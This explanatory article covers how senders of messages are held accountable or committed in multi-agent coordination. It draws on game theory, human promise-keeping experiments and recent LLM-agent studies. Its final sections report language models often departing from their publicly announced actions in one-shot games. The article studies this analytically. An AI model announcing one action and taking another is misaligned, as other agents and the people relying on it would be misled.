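# Accountability and commitment of message senders in multi-agent coordination

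## What does it mean to hold a sender to a message?

Agents that work together, whether they are people, firms or computer programs, coordinate largely by sending each other messages. The receiver has to decide whether to act on a message, often with no way of checking it first. Accountability and commitment can each give the receiver a reason to rely on it. A sender is accountable for a message when others can trace the message to it, ask it to justify the message and make it bear a consequence. A sender is committed when it has, in advance, removed its own option to go back on the message or given itself something to lose by doing so. Economists, lawyers and scholars of public administration have long studied both among people. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs with their own goals interact, have adapted these ideas to software. Holding senders to their messages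 has become a practical question with LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools and messages, each with its own prompt, memory and permissions.

Consider two LLM agents that share a computing cluster but belong to different companies. Each does routine work for its principal, the company on whose behalf it acts. A third agent, which coordinates projects between the companies, sends both the same message, telling them to stop their routine work at noon and start merging the two customer databases, and that the other agent will join in. The merge is useful only if both agents do it, so an agent that starts alone gains nothing from its afternoon's work. Neither can see what the other has chosen until it is too late to switch. At noon, one agent starts the merge while the other continues its routine work.

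### Reports, promises, threats and instructions

The stranded agent's grounds for complaint against the coordinator depend on the kind of message it received. Designers of languages for software agents sort messages by what the sender does in sending them. Singh (2018) gives examples in the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*: "The shipment will arrive on Wednesday" informs, "Send me these socks" requests, and "I'll pay you $5" promises. Adding threats to this list helps when considering breach.

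A report fails if it is false, whether the sender made an honest mistake or lied. If the report was about a shipment, for example, the receiver usually learns only that the shipment did not come. If anyone ever finds out whether the sender lied, it is by asking what the sender knew at the time.

A sender breaks a promise through later conduct, as when the sender of "I'll pay you $5" does not pay. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that the parties often cannot observe whether a promise has been kept. His examples include a voter who sells his vote in a secret election and a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". The parties then have to tie the bargain to something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. For example, the buyer of the vote can agree to pay if the candidate wins.

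A broken threat differs from a broken promise because the receiver benefits from the breach. Someone who announces that he will fight if attacked, and would fight anyway, is only communicating his own incentives. Schelling is interested in threats to do something the sender would rather not do when the time comes, such as bumping a car that does not yield the right of way. The sender has to carry out such a threat only if it fails, and breaks it by doing nothing. The receiver then escapes punishment and has little reason to complain, but the sender's later threats become less credible. Schelling therefore treats the pledge behind a threat as made to a third party, real or fictitious, whereas a promise is made to the receiver, who can release the sender from it.

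An instruction such as "Start at noon" is neither true nor false, and taken alone it doesn't commit the sender to anything. But receivers often follow instructions because the sender has encouraged them to believe something about what others will do. In the database case, the agent believed that the other agent would join it. The coordinator had implied a promise to that effect, and broke it. However, the coordinator does not control the other agent, so the implied promise may amount to no more than a report ("I have told the other agent to start"), which was true. The coordinator will prefer this narrow reading, and the agent that lost an afternoon of work will dispute it. Researchers on multi-agent systems write such obligations down as social commitments, owed by one agent to another, so that the parties can check which reading holds.

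An instruction can also do harm when nobody has broken a promise. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) tell a fictional story about robots and drones working after an earthquake. A human operator orders the mapping drones to fly more often and to postpone their maintenance checks so that they can. The drones comply, and a few days later several of them stop functioning. The operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician about the likely effects. The operator had promised the drones nothing, but the supervisor faults the operator for giving the order without the care it needed. An inquiry like this has to establish what the sender knew or should have checked, and perhaps also whether the receiver ought to have refused. Those questions don't arise when an inquiry only has to check whether an agent turned up at noon.

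### Trace, answer, consequence

Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European Union institutions, compares the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposes a narrow definition that later writers have relied on heavily. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to be able to serve as either actor or forum, and they use much the same sequence, with phases of information, debate and judgement.

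Bovens could assume that the forum knows who the actor is, as a parliament knows which minister it has summoned. The receiver of a message from software often doesn't know this, so for messages the sequence has to start one step earlier, with identifying the actor, which makes three steps in all.

1. Someone traces the message to its sender. The stranded agent needs evidence that the noon message came from the coordinator, and not from an impostor using its name, and it needs to know who runs the coordinator.
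2. The sender answers for the message. The coordinator explains why it told each agent that the other would join, and takes questions about the explanation.
3. The sender bears a consequence if the answer is not good enough.

The second step requires the sender to keep records well before anyone complains. Cranefield and Oren note that an agent can give an account only if it has recorded the state of the world when it decided, the options it considered, its reasons and the results it observed. They leave open how much detail is enough, and they doubt that a provably correct answer exists.

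On the third step, Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. He nevertheless writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions", partly because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still be very effective in securing redress. Cranefield and Oren also list remedies other than punishment: putting the error right, compensating the victim, and changing procedures so that the failure does not recur. In the earthquake story, the remedy is a new rule that operators must consult a technician before they reduce maintenance. The rule should improve the next order, but it barely burdens the operator, so it gives a careless or dishonest sender little reason to behave better beforehand. A sanction in the strict sense does give such a reason, because it leaves the sender worse off.

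Holding a sender to a message takes more than causal responsibility or transparency. A person can be causally responsible for an event without being accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren repeat the example of a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty between two strangers, who then meet and marry. A public log of every message the coordinator sent would help with tracing, but it would not oblige the coordinator to explain anything.

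Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) would drop the first two steps. In *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, they call an entity accountable for obeying a policy if every violation carries some chance of punishment, whether or not anyone then inflicts it. Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off than it would have been without the violation, leaving aside unrelated luck. Nobody has to identify the violator. Their example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who misstates what the object is worth to her can lose by it but cannot gain, even if no one ever learns that she did it.

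This is a real objection to treating accountability and identification as the same thing, but it applies only partly to messages. The auction works because its rules already make a misstatement costly. A coordinator that sends a false assurance to a stranger faces no comparable rule unless the parties arranged one beforehand, so someone has to find the coordinator before imposing any penalty on it. If no one answers for the assurance, it is also impossible to tell whether it was a lie or a mistake.

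### Binding the sender beforehand

Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, with actors answering to a forum after they act. He adds that it also works by anticipation, since people who expect questions behave differently. But anticipation influences a sender only as far as it believes that someone will trace the message and penalize it. Commitment acts directly on the choice, before the sender makes it. Suppose the coordinator deposits money with a third party, to go to any agent that starts the merge and finds itself alone. That agent then receives the money without having to win an argument with the coordinator.

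*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term commitment device for any mechanism that can enforce a commitment, such as an escrow payment or a legal contract. The underlying idea is Schelling's. In a later note on his book, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls realizing in graduate school that a bargainer's power over an adversary may depend on the power to bind himself.

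That power depends on other conditions. Schelling observes in the essay that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because it could not make a promise worth having. He also lists parties who may be unable to strike a bargain for similar reasons. One is a contractor who is beyond the reach of a sanction because he has no assets to pay damages and his country does not imprison debtors. Another is anyone who has no "audience" to whom he can pledge his reputation, and so no record that others will consult.

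AI agents fit this list uncomfortably well. They are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a court has nobody to summon unless someone has linked the agent to a person or a company. They call such a link identity binding and compare it to the licence plate that ties a car to its driver. Most of the other arrangements lean on it:

- A record needs an identity to attach to. Chan and colleagues doubt that a report about an anonymous agent would contain enough for anyone to investigate. They also expect false reports, which are easier to file in bulk when nobody checks who is filing them.
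- A sanction needs an identity, so that the cost lands on the right party, and a record, so that someone can show that a breach took place.
- A record can itself become a sanction when others read it and refuse to deal with the sender. This works only if the sender wants future dealings and has to conduct them under the same name. Schelling makes the same point about threats: nobody can pledge a reputation behind one without continuity between the present issue and later ones.

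A commitment device can replace part of this structure. The coordinator's deposit protects the stranded agent even if the two never meet again and the agent never learns who runs the coordinator, because the coordinator has already handed over the money. Somebody still has to establish that the other agent failed to start, so a deposit needs evidence of the breach more than it needs the sender's identity. Chan and colleagues describe this limit for smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. A smart contract about the appearance of a building is useless without a reliable digital source of information about the building. The device must also be somewhere the sender's side cannot reach. If the commitment is a change to the agent's own weights, the user can get out of it by shutting the agent down.

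### Payoffs and the joint-task game

Whether a sender keeps its word, and whether a receiver should believe it, depends on what each stands to gain. In game theory, a payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the others' actions. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own action. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. A message is credible when the receiver has reason to believe it, given what the sender stands to gain. Sanctions and deposits change payoffs, but cheap talk does not. Cheap talk means messages that are free to send, bind nobody and give an enforcer nothing to verify.

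A sender may care less about the consequences of a broken promise because many of them arrive late. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit received next round. At δ = 0.9, one unit next round is worth 0.9 today, and one unit the round after is worth 0.81. One unit in every future round is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total, which is 9 at δ = 0.9 but only 1 at δ = 0.5. Suppose a sender can gain 3 today by breaking a promise but will then lose 1 in every later round because others no longer trust it. It does better to keep the promise at δ = 0.9 and to break it at δ = 0.5. A low δ may reflect impatience or a good chance that the interaction will soon end.

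The payoffs for the two agents' database merge come from a game that the game theorist Robert Aumann used in 1990. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reprints it. The game is a variant of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each agent chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the table gives the payoff to the agent whose choice is in the left-hand column.

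| | The other agent joins | The other agent stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 9 | 0 |
| Stay out | 8 | 7 |

If both agents join, each gets 9. If both stay out, each gets 7. If only one joins, it gets 0 and the other gets 8, because the agent that stays out has the cluster to itself while its neighbour is away at the merge, and so finishes more routine work. The game has two equilibria in which each agent settles on a single action, one where both join and one where both stay out.

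## When does a message that binds nobody still coordinate agents?

Since the joint-task game has two equilibria, each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a message might settle that expectation. Suppose one agent can tell the other "I will join" before they choose. This message is cheap talk, which means it does not affect payoffs directly. But people act on what they hear, and their actions do affect payoffs, so Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think it is a verbal confusion to conclude that the receiver should ignore the message. A receiver with false beliefs will choose badly, and when the sender's interests are close enough to the receiver's, the sender suffers too. Such a sender has reason to tell the truth even if it would willingly lie whenever lying benefited it.

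### Reports about what the sender knows

Farrell and Rabin start with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco, the company hiring her, thinks the two are equally likely. It can offer her a demanding or an undemanding job. The table gives Sally's payoff first, then Rayco's.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
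| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally can tell Rayco whether her ability is high or low. If she lied, she would end up in a job that bores or overwhelms her and get 0. Rayco knows this and believes her. But he can learn nothing from her claim if one number changes, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors performance. Sally will then claim high ability whether or not she has it.

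Most senders' interests partly overlap with the receiver's. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this case in 1982, and *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes their result. In their model, the sender knows a number that matters to both parties, the receiver chooses an action, and the sender's ideal action differs systematically from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which range the number falls in.

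Vague messages help because they leave a sender only large exaggerations to choose from, and these can overshoot what it wants. For example, an agent needs some share of a cluster's capacity, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The coordinator wants to allot exactly what the agent needs, while the agent would like 0.05 more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the allotment and its own ideal. If the coordinator took exact figures at face value, the agent would add 0.05. If the coordinator then subtracted 0.05, the agent would add 0.10, and so on, so the coordinator cannot rely on exact figures. It can rely on three coarse messages: "low" if the agent needs less than 0.13, "medium" up to 0.47 and "high" above that. The coordinator allots the midpoint of the reported range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An agent that needs 0.10 would like 0.15. Saying "medium"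 would overshoot that by 0.15, whereas "low" leaves it only 0.08 short, so it tells the truth. With a greater conflict of interest the ranges become fewer and wider, and once the agent wants at least 0.25 more than it needs, the coordinator learns nothing from its messages.

Shared interests make an informative equilibrium possible, but they do not guarantee it. Sally has no reason to choose her words with care if Rayco ignores them, and Rayco is right to ignore them if they have nothing to do with her ability. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. In the first version of the hiring example, babbling would lead Rayco to always offer the undemanding job. Rayco's average payoff would fall from 2 to 1.5, and Sally's from 1.5 to 0.5. As Crawford explains, the usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do not remove babbling, because they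 compare payoffs and all cheap-talk messages have the same direct payoff.

Farrell and Rabin nevertheless call babbling absurd in a case like Sally's. People who share a language start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a message can fail because receivers disbelieve it, but not because they don't understand it. This assumption is reasonable for people who share a language but less safe for software. If a company sets its agent to discard all messages from outside agents, those agents gain nothing by making their messages accurate, and the policy may then look justified.

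### Statements about what the sender will do

"I will join" is about the sender's own future choice, so the receiver can also ask whether the sender will have a reason to follow through. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from. Susan says she is going to the second one. Her message is self-signalling, meaning that she wants Roberto to believe it if and only if it is true. If she thinks he believes her, she also has a reason to go there, because she expects to find him there. This makes the message self-committing, meaning that the sender has an incentive to carry it out if the receiver believes it.

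A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has neither property. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners, Susan and Roberto, choose high or low effort, and each does better with low effort whatever the other does. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do, and she has no reason to keep her promise even if he believes it.

The joint-task game falls between these two cases, which is why Aumann chose it. "I will join" is self-committing, because a sender that expects the other agent to join gets 9 by joining and 8 by staying out. It is not self-signalling, because a sender that plans to stay out also wants to be believed, since it gets 8 if the other agent joins and only 7 if it does not. Both kinds of sender therefore send the same message, and a receiver that thought the sender had a 60% chance of joining should still think so afterwards. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*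 (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

A sender may plan to stay out even though both agents do best by joining, because joining is risky. Let p be the probability that the other agent joins. Joining then yields 9p on average, and staying out yields 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Joining is at least as good when 9p ≥ 7 + p, which means p must be at least 7/8. Even at p = 0.8, joining yields 7.2 and staying out yields 7.8. The same threshold applies to how likely the sender thinks the receiver is to act on the message. If that probability is below 7/8, the sender should stay out, and it loses nothing by sending the message anyway.

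Farrell replied in a 1988 article that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the sender decides what to do before choosing its message, but that "matters are rather unclear" if the message comes first. A sender that has not yet decided can announce that it will join, expect the receiver to believe it, and then find that joining is its best choice. In 1996, Farrell and Rabin wrote that they found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the two players coordinate. The two sides disagree about what receivers believe and what senders expect them to believe. The payoffs do not determine those beliefs, so both positions are logically consistent.

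### Testing the dispute on people

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared play with no messages, with messages from one player, and with simultaneous messages from both. In one of their games, each player got 1,000 points if both took the risky action (the equivalent of joining), a lone risk-taker got nothing, and a player who took the safe action always got 800. Charness reports that over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players took the risky action in 0% of cases without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. These results do not test Aumann's objection, because a player who has chosen the safe action gains nothing by misleading the other.

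Clark, Kay and Sefton supplied that motive in a 1997 experiment, which Charness also reports. They raised the payoff for playing safe against a risk-taker from 800 to 900 and lowered the payoff when both play safe to 700, which puts the threshold at 7/8. When both players had announced the risky action, they took it only 50% of the time, compared with 96% when the same researchers repeated the Cooper game. This is the best evidence for Aumann, since players could send the same announcements in both games and only the payoffs differed. Messages still increased how often players took the risky action, from 19% to 42%.

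Charness ran his own test in Barcelona with 252 participants, most of them students. They played ten periods with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player marked a slip to show which action they intended to play, and the other read it before choosing. He used three sets of payoffs, one Aumann's multiplied by ten, with thresholds of 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. To test Farrell's point about timing, he had some senders fix their action before writing the message, and the receivers knew this. He also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether people felt bound by a written message regardless of incentives. In the table, "joining" means the cooperative action in each game.

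| Condition | Senders who announced joining | Announcers who then joined, or had already chosen to | Pairs in which both joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message first, then choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Choice first, then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| No message | n/a | n/a | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When the message came first, talk worked very well, and about equally well for all three sets of payoffs. But the margin was thin in Aumann's own game. Of the 89 senders who announced that they would join, 79 did. That is 88.8%, just above the 87.5% needed for the average receiver to do better by joining than by staying out. Receivers were right to believe the senders, but would have been wrong if two more had broken their word.

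The results with the order reversed look much more like what Aumann described. Of the 95 senders who had already chosen to stay out, 63 announced that they were joining. Results also varied widely between groups of six. When the sender announced joining, senders and receivers in one group joined in 60 of 60 choices, while those in another joined in 3 of 46. Charness's most conservative statistical test found no significant difference between this condition and having no messages, although less strict tests suggested a small benefit.

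Charness says that the order of the two decisions should not matter to a fully rational player. He suggests that when senders choose before they write the message, their self-interest is easier to see. If he is right, messages work in the normal order partly because people do not think about the motive to mislead. He allows that more sophisticated players might behave the same way in both conditions. An LLM agent often settles on a plan before it writes to others, and a receiver that knows this is in the same position as the receivers in Charness's reversed condition.

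It remains unclear why Clark and colleagues found so much less coordination than Charness. Charness used the same payoffs with one-way messages, and both players joined in 101 of 120 cases, so the payoffs alone do not explain the difference. He suspects that two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret than one, and that a handwritten message may be more credible than a computer message. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) models inexperienced players who reason only a few steps ahead about each other. In the model, letting the other player send a message too improves payoffs in some games and harms them in others.

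### Testing messages between language models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, looked for a related effect in LLM agents. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or one of two other games, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. The prompts framed each game in six ways, for example as a business or a team interaction. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent wrote a one-sentence message before every round and saw the other's message before choosing a move.

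The main outcome is switching, meaning how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. Messages cut it from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and rose significantly in 5, all of which had a social or team framing. Much of the average drop comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they changed their action in 94% and 92% of transitions, mostly alternating between the two actions. Messages reduced their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

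In the stag hunt, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose from 56% to 83% with messages. This game is a much easier test than Aumann's. The payoffs were 5 for joint cooperation, 3 for playing safe against a cooperator, 1 if both play safe and 0 for cooperating alone, so an agent should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 1/3. Qwen and Granite account for nearly all of the gain. Falcon and Gemma already cooperated about 87% and 91% of the time without messages, and hardly changed. Joint cooperation also rose in the prisoner's dilemma, from 42% to 72%, although a promise to cooperate there is neither self-committing nor self-signalling in a single round. This does not contradict the theory, because repeated play with an unknown end can support cooperation, but it raises the possibility that the models were responding to something other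 than the sender's incentives.

Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replaying recorded decisions and changing only the text that the model saw just before choosing. They showed it either the partner's real message or a few irrelevant sentences beginning "The sky is blue," which they presented either as unrelated text or as a message from the partner. The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with showing no text. A negative number means that the text increased expected switching.

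| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Irrelevant text, presented as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Qwen was the only model for which the real message clearly did more than irrelevant text labelled as irrelevant. For Falcon, a statement about the colour of the sky helped as much as the partner's message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message made little difference compared with silence. Lorè and colleagues suspect that Granite's large overall improvement came from earlier messages, the agent's own messages or the accumulated history. Content still mattered to a lesser degree, since in all four models a real message left the agent steadier than nonsense attributed to the partner.

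How the models responded to a message also depended on whether the partner had cooperated in the previous round. For Gemma, a self-interested message produced 12 points more expected switching than a cooperative one when the partner had cooperated, and 24 points less when the partner had not.

These are all small models, and Lorè and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to larger or reasoning-focused ones. Switching also measures only steadiness, so an agent that announces cooperation every round and never cooperates would score as perfectly steady.

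### Instructions from a mediator

The coordinator in the database case takes no part in the merge. It tells both agents to join, and each agent has to judge whether the coordinator sent the other agent the same instruction and whether the other agent will follow it. If each is 93% likely and the two are independent, the other agent will join with a probability of 86.5%, just short of 7/8, so an agent with these estimates should stay out. An instruction passed through a coordinator therefore has to be more reliable at each step than a direct promise does.

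Both agents in that game prefer the same outcome, but talk achieves less when agents prefer different ones. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, found that even a small conflict of interest prevents cheap talk from producing complete coordination. Each agent announces the outcome it likes best, and the announcements are incompatible. A mediator can do better, because it can tell each agent only what that agent needs to know.

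The game of Chicken shows how a message that binds nobody can still coordinate agents. Suppose two agents want the same block of computing time, and each can claim it or give way. If both give way, they share it, and if both claim it, both jobs crash. The table shows the payoff to the agent whose choice is on the left.

| | The other agent gives way | The other agent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6 | 2 |
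| Claim | 7 | 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one agent claims and the other gives way, and each agent prefers to be the one that claims. If a coin toss decides which agent claims, each gets 4.5 on average. In another equilibrium, each agent independently gives way with probability 2/3. Each then gets 4.67 on average, but both jobs crash one time in nine.

Now the coordinator announces a rule. It will pick one of three pairs of recommendations with equal probability: both give way, only the first agent claims, or only the second agent claims. It will tell each agent its own recommendation and nothing else. Whether the agents should follow depends on the obedience condition. Let μ(a, b) be the announced probability that the coordinator recommends a to this agent and b to the other, and let u(a, b) be this agent's payoff when they play those actions. For every recommendation a and every alternative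 a′, the condition requires that

Σ μ(a, b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ μ(a, b) · u(a′, b),

where both sums run over the other agent's possible recommendations b. Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing a turns the weights into the agent's beliefs about the other agent's recommendation, given its own. The condition therefore means that, whatever an agent hears, following it must pay at least as much as doing anything else, provided the other agent also follows. A rule that meets this condition for every agent is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that also goes back to Aumann.

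The coordinator's rule passes:

- An agent that hears "claim" knows that the other heard "give way". It gets 7 by obeying and 6 by giving way instead.
- An agent that hears "give way" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. Obeying pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average. Claiming pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Each agent gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average, more than from the coin toss or from independent choices, and the jobs never crash. This works only because the recommendations are private. If an agent told to give way knew that the other had been told the same, it would claim the block and get 7. According to Farrell and Rabin, informal talk usually lacks this control over who learns what. Unmediated talk can still link people's choices to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) let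 people talk freely before a simple game and found that the players' behavior did not fit the independent choices assumed in a Nash equilibrium.

This calculation holds only if the coordinator keeps to the announced probabilities. Let q be the probability that an agent who hears "give way" assigns to the other having heard it too. Obeying gives an expected payoff of 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q, and claiming gives 7q, so the agent should give way only if q is no more than 2/3. Under the announced rule, q is 1/2. A well-meaning coordinator might notice that the agents get 6 each when both give way, and start recommending that every time. This would work while the agents still believed the announced rule. Once they worked out the new one, q would be 1, both would claim, and both would get 0.

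Obedience also doesn't show that the coordinator is keeping to its rule. Suppose it favours the first agent and always tells that agent to claim. The second agent will still give way, even if it knows this, because giving way yields 2 and claiming yields 0. But it now gets 2 per round instead of an average of 5. It can detect the change from its own messages, since it is never told to claim. Other departures from the rule are harder to detect. If the coordinator draws each agent's recommendation separately, with a 2/3 probability of "give way", each agent hears "claim" as often as before, but sometimes both hear it at once and both jobs crash.

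After a crash, an agent that obeyed the coordinator sees only that the other agent also claimed. Either the other agent disobeyed or the coordinator told both to claim. Someone who could read both sets of recommendations could tell which happened, but the agent can only ask the other agent, which has an incentive to say it followed instructions whether or not it did.

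## Do people and AI agents keep promises that nothing enforces?

In the joint-task game, a sender that expects the receiver to believe its promise gains by keeping it. With many other promises, the sender would do better by breaking them, the receiver cannot prove the breach, and the two will never deal with each other again. A sender that cares only about its own payoff will break such promises. Many people keep such promises anyway, and economists have run experiments to find out why. More recently, researchers have begun to run similar tests on LLM agents.

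### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied unenforced promises with paid participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The receiver first decides whether to enter a partnership with the sender. If she stays out, each gets $5. If she enters, the sender can keep $14 and leave her nothing, or he can cooperate. If he cooperates, he gets $10, and she has a 5/6 chance of getting $12 and a 1/6 chance of getting nothing. In some sessions, the sender could write her a message before she decided. The experimenters never told her what he had chosen, so if she got nothing, she could not tell whether he had broken a promise or she had been unlucky.

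In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 44% of senders cooperated without messages and 67% cooperated when they could write. When the experiment was repeated with $7 for staying out, the rates were 25% and 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the senders who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing. Senders chose whether to promise, so part of this gap may exist because people who already meant to cooperate were more willing to say so. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the overall rate of cooperation also rose from 34% to 57% when senders could write. Messages from the receiver to the sender had no such effect.

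Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt aversion, meaning that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let τ be the probability of cooperation that the sender thinks the receiver has in mind. She then expects 10τ dollars on average, and if he keeps the $14 he disappoints her by that amount. Let γ stand for how strongly he feels this. He cooperates if

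14 − γ · 10τ < 10,

which means that γτ must be above 0.4. A sender with γ = 0.6 cooperates only if he thinks she puts the probability above two-thirds. A promise can tip the balance, because it raises what he thinks she expects. The participants' own estimates fit this account. When senders could write and staying out paid $5, those who cooperated thought on average that receivers expected a cooperation rate of 73%. Those who did not cooperate put it at 45%.

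Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, objected that people's estimates of what others expect might follow from their choices instead of causing them. Someone who has decided to cooperate may assume that others can predict it. He also proposed a simpler motive, that people prefer to keep their word whatever the other person expects. To separate the two explanations, he had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, and most of them exchanged promises to cooperate. A random draw then decided which of the two would choose whether to cooperate. In half of the pairs, Vanberg replaced the recipient with someone from another pair. The person choosing knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat. Recipients did not know whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise expected as much after a switch as without one.

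| Situation of the person choosing | What they thought the recipient expected (0 to 1) | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Had promised this recipient | 0.80 | 73% |
| Had promised someone else; someone else had promised this recipient | 0.76 | 54% |
| Had promised someone else; nobody had promised this recipient | 0.62 | 52% |
| Had chatted with this recipient but promised nothing | 0.60 | 52% |

When someone else had made the promise, the person choosing knew that the recipient's expectations had risen, but this made almost no difference to their choice. Making a promise themselves raised cooperation by about 20 percentage points, and only towards the person they had promised. This is strong evidence that guilt over disappointed expectations does not explain the effect of promises. Such guilt may still influence people, since those who thought that more was expected of them were more likely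 to cooperate. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* addresses a third possible explanation, that participants behaved well because the experimenters were watching. It reports a rerun of the Santa Barbara experiment under a double-blind procedure, which hides each person's choices from the experimenters, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Vanberg's participants behaved as if promises made by someone else had not been made. With an LLM agent, it is often unclear whose promise it is, because one run of a model may make a promise that another run has to keep, with only a line in its prompt as a record of it.

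### Promises that researchers wrote for the model

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games. The players volunteer for a costly job, split a restaurant bill, choose whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when half empty, fish in a shared lake, pay into a common pool, or work on a project whose reward depends on whoever works least. In each game, all players first publicly announce what they will do. Each then privately chooses an action, with no penalty for not doing what they announced.

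Only one player at a time was a real model. Shi and colleagues wrote all the announcements, including the one attributed to the model, and tested the possible combinations of announcements for groups of three, four and five. They asked each model about each combination five times and used its most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made little difference.

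The paper sorts these breaches by whether the agent would gain and whether the group would lose if everyone else did as announced. The table's third column shows how often the models committed each type of breach when the announcements made it possible. These rates have different denominators, so they do not add up to 100%. The last column is an average calculated from the paper's results for each model, game and group size, and its figures add up to the overall rate.

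| Type of breach | Effect | Rate when possible | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Agent gains, group is no worse off | 72.9% | 29% |
| Selfish | Agent gains, group loses | 38.4% | 16% |
| Altruistic | Agent does not gain, group does | 27.7% | 3% |
| Sabotaging | Neither gains | 19.3% | 9% |

About half of the breaches were win-win, and little more than a quarter were selfish. Shi and colleagues attribute some of the sabotaging breaches to mistakes about thresholds, such as catching so many fish that the lake collapses.

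But a win-win breach is harmless only if the other players keep their word. Suppose three agents share the lake, which collapses if they take more than nine fish between them. Each announces that it will take one. An agent that sees the other two announcements can take five, for a total of seven, and nobody loses anything. If all three reason this way, they take fifteen fish, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Breaches that Shi and colleagues count as harmless individually can therefore combine to harm an agent that plans around such announcements.

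It is harder to tell from the breaches how the models regard promises. Each model was told that its goal was to maximize its final payout, then given its announcement as a plain fact and asked for its "actual action". The instructions did not call the announcement a promise or mention that anyone had relied on it. In a game with one round and no penalty, a model that follows these instructions should ignore its announcement whenever another action pays more.

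GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini seem to have ignored their announcements and chosen whatever paid them most. In the common-pool game with three players, each token contributed returns only half a token to the player who contributed it, so a player always earns the most by keeping everything. A player can announce any contribution from zero to five. An agent that always contributes nothing will contradict five of the six possible announcements, or 83%, even if it never reads them. Both models scored 83%. In the restaurant game, the expensive dish always pays more for the person ordering it, and an agent that always orders it will contradict one announcement in two. Both models scored 50%. The scores are not evidence that either model was trying to mislead anyone.

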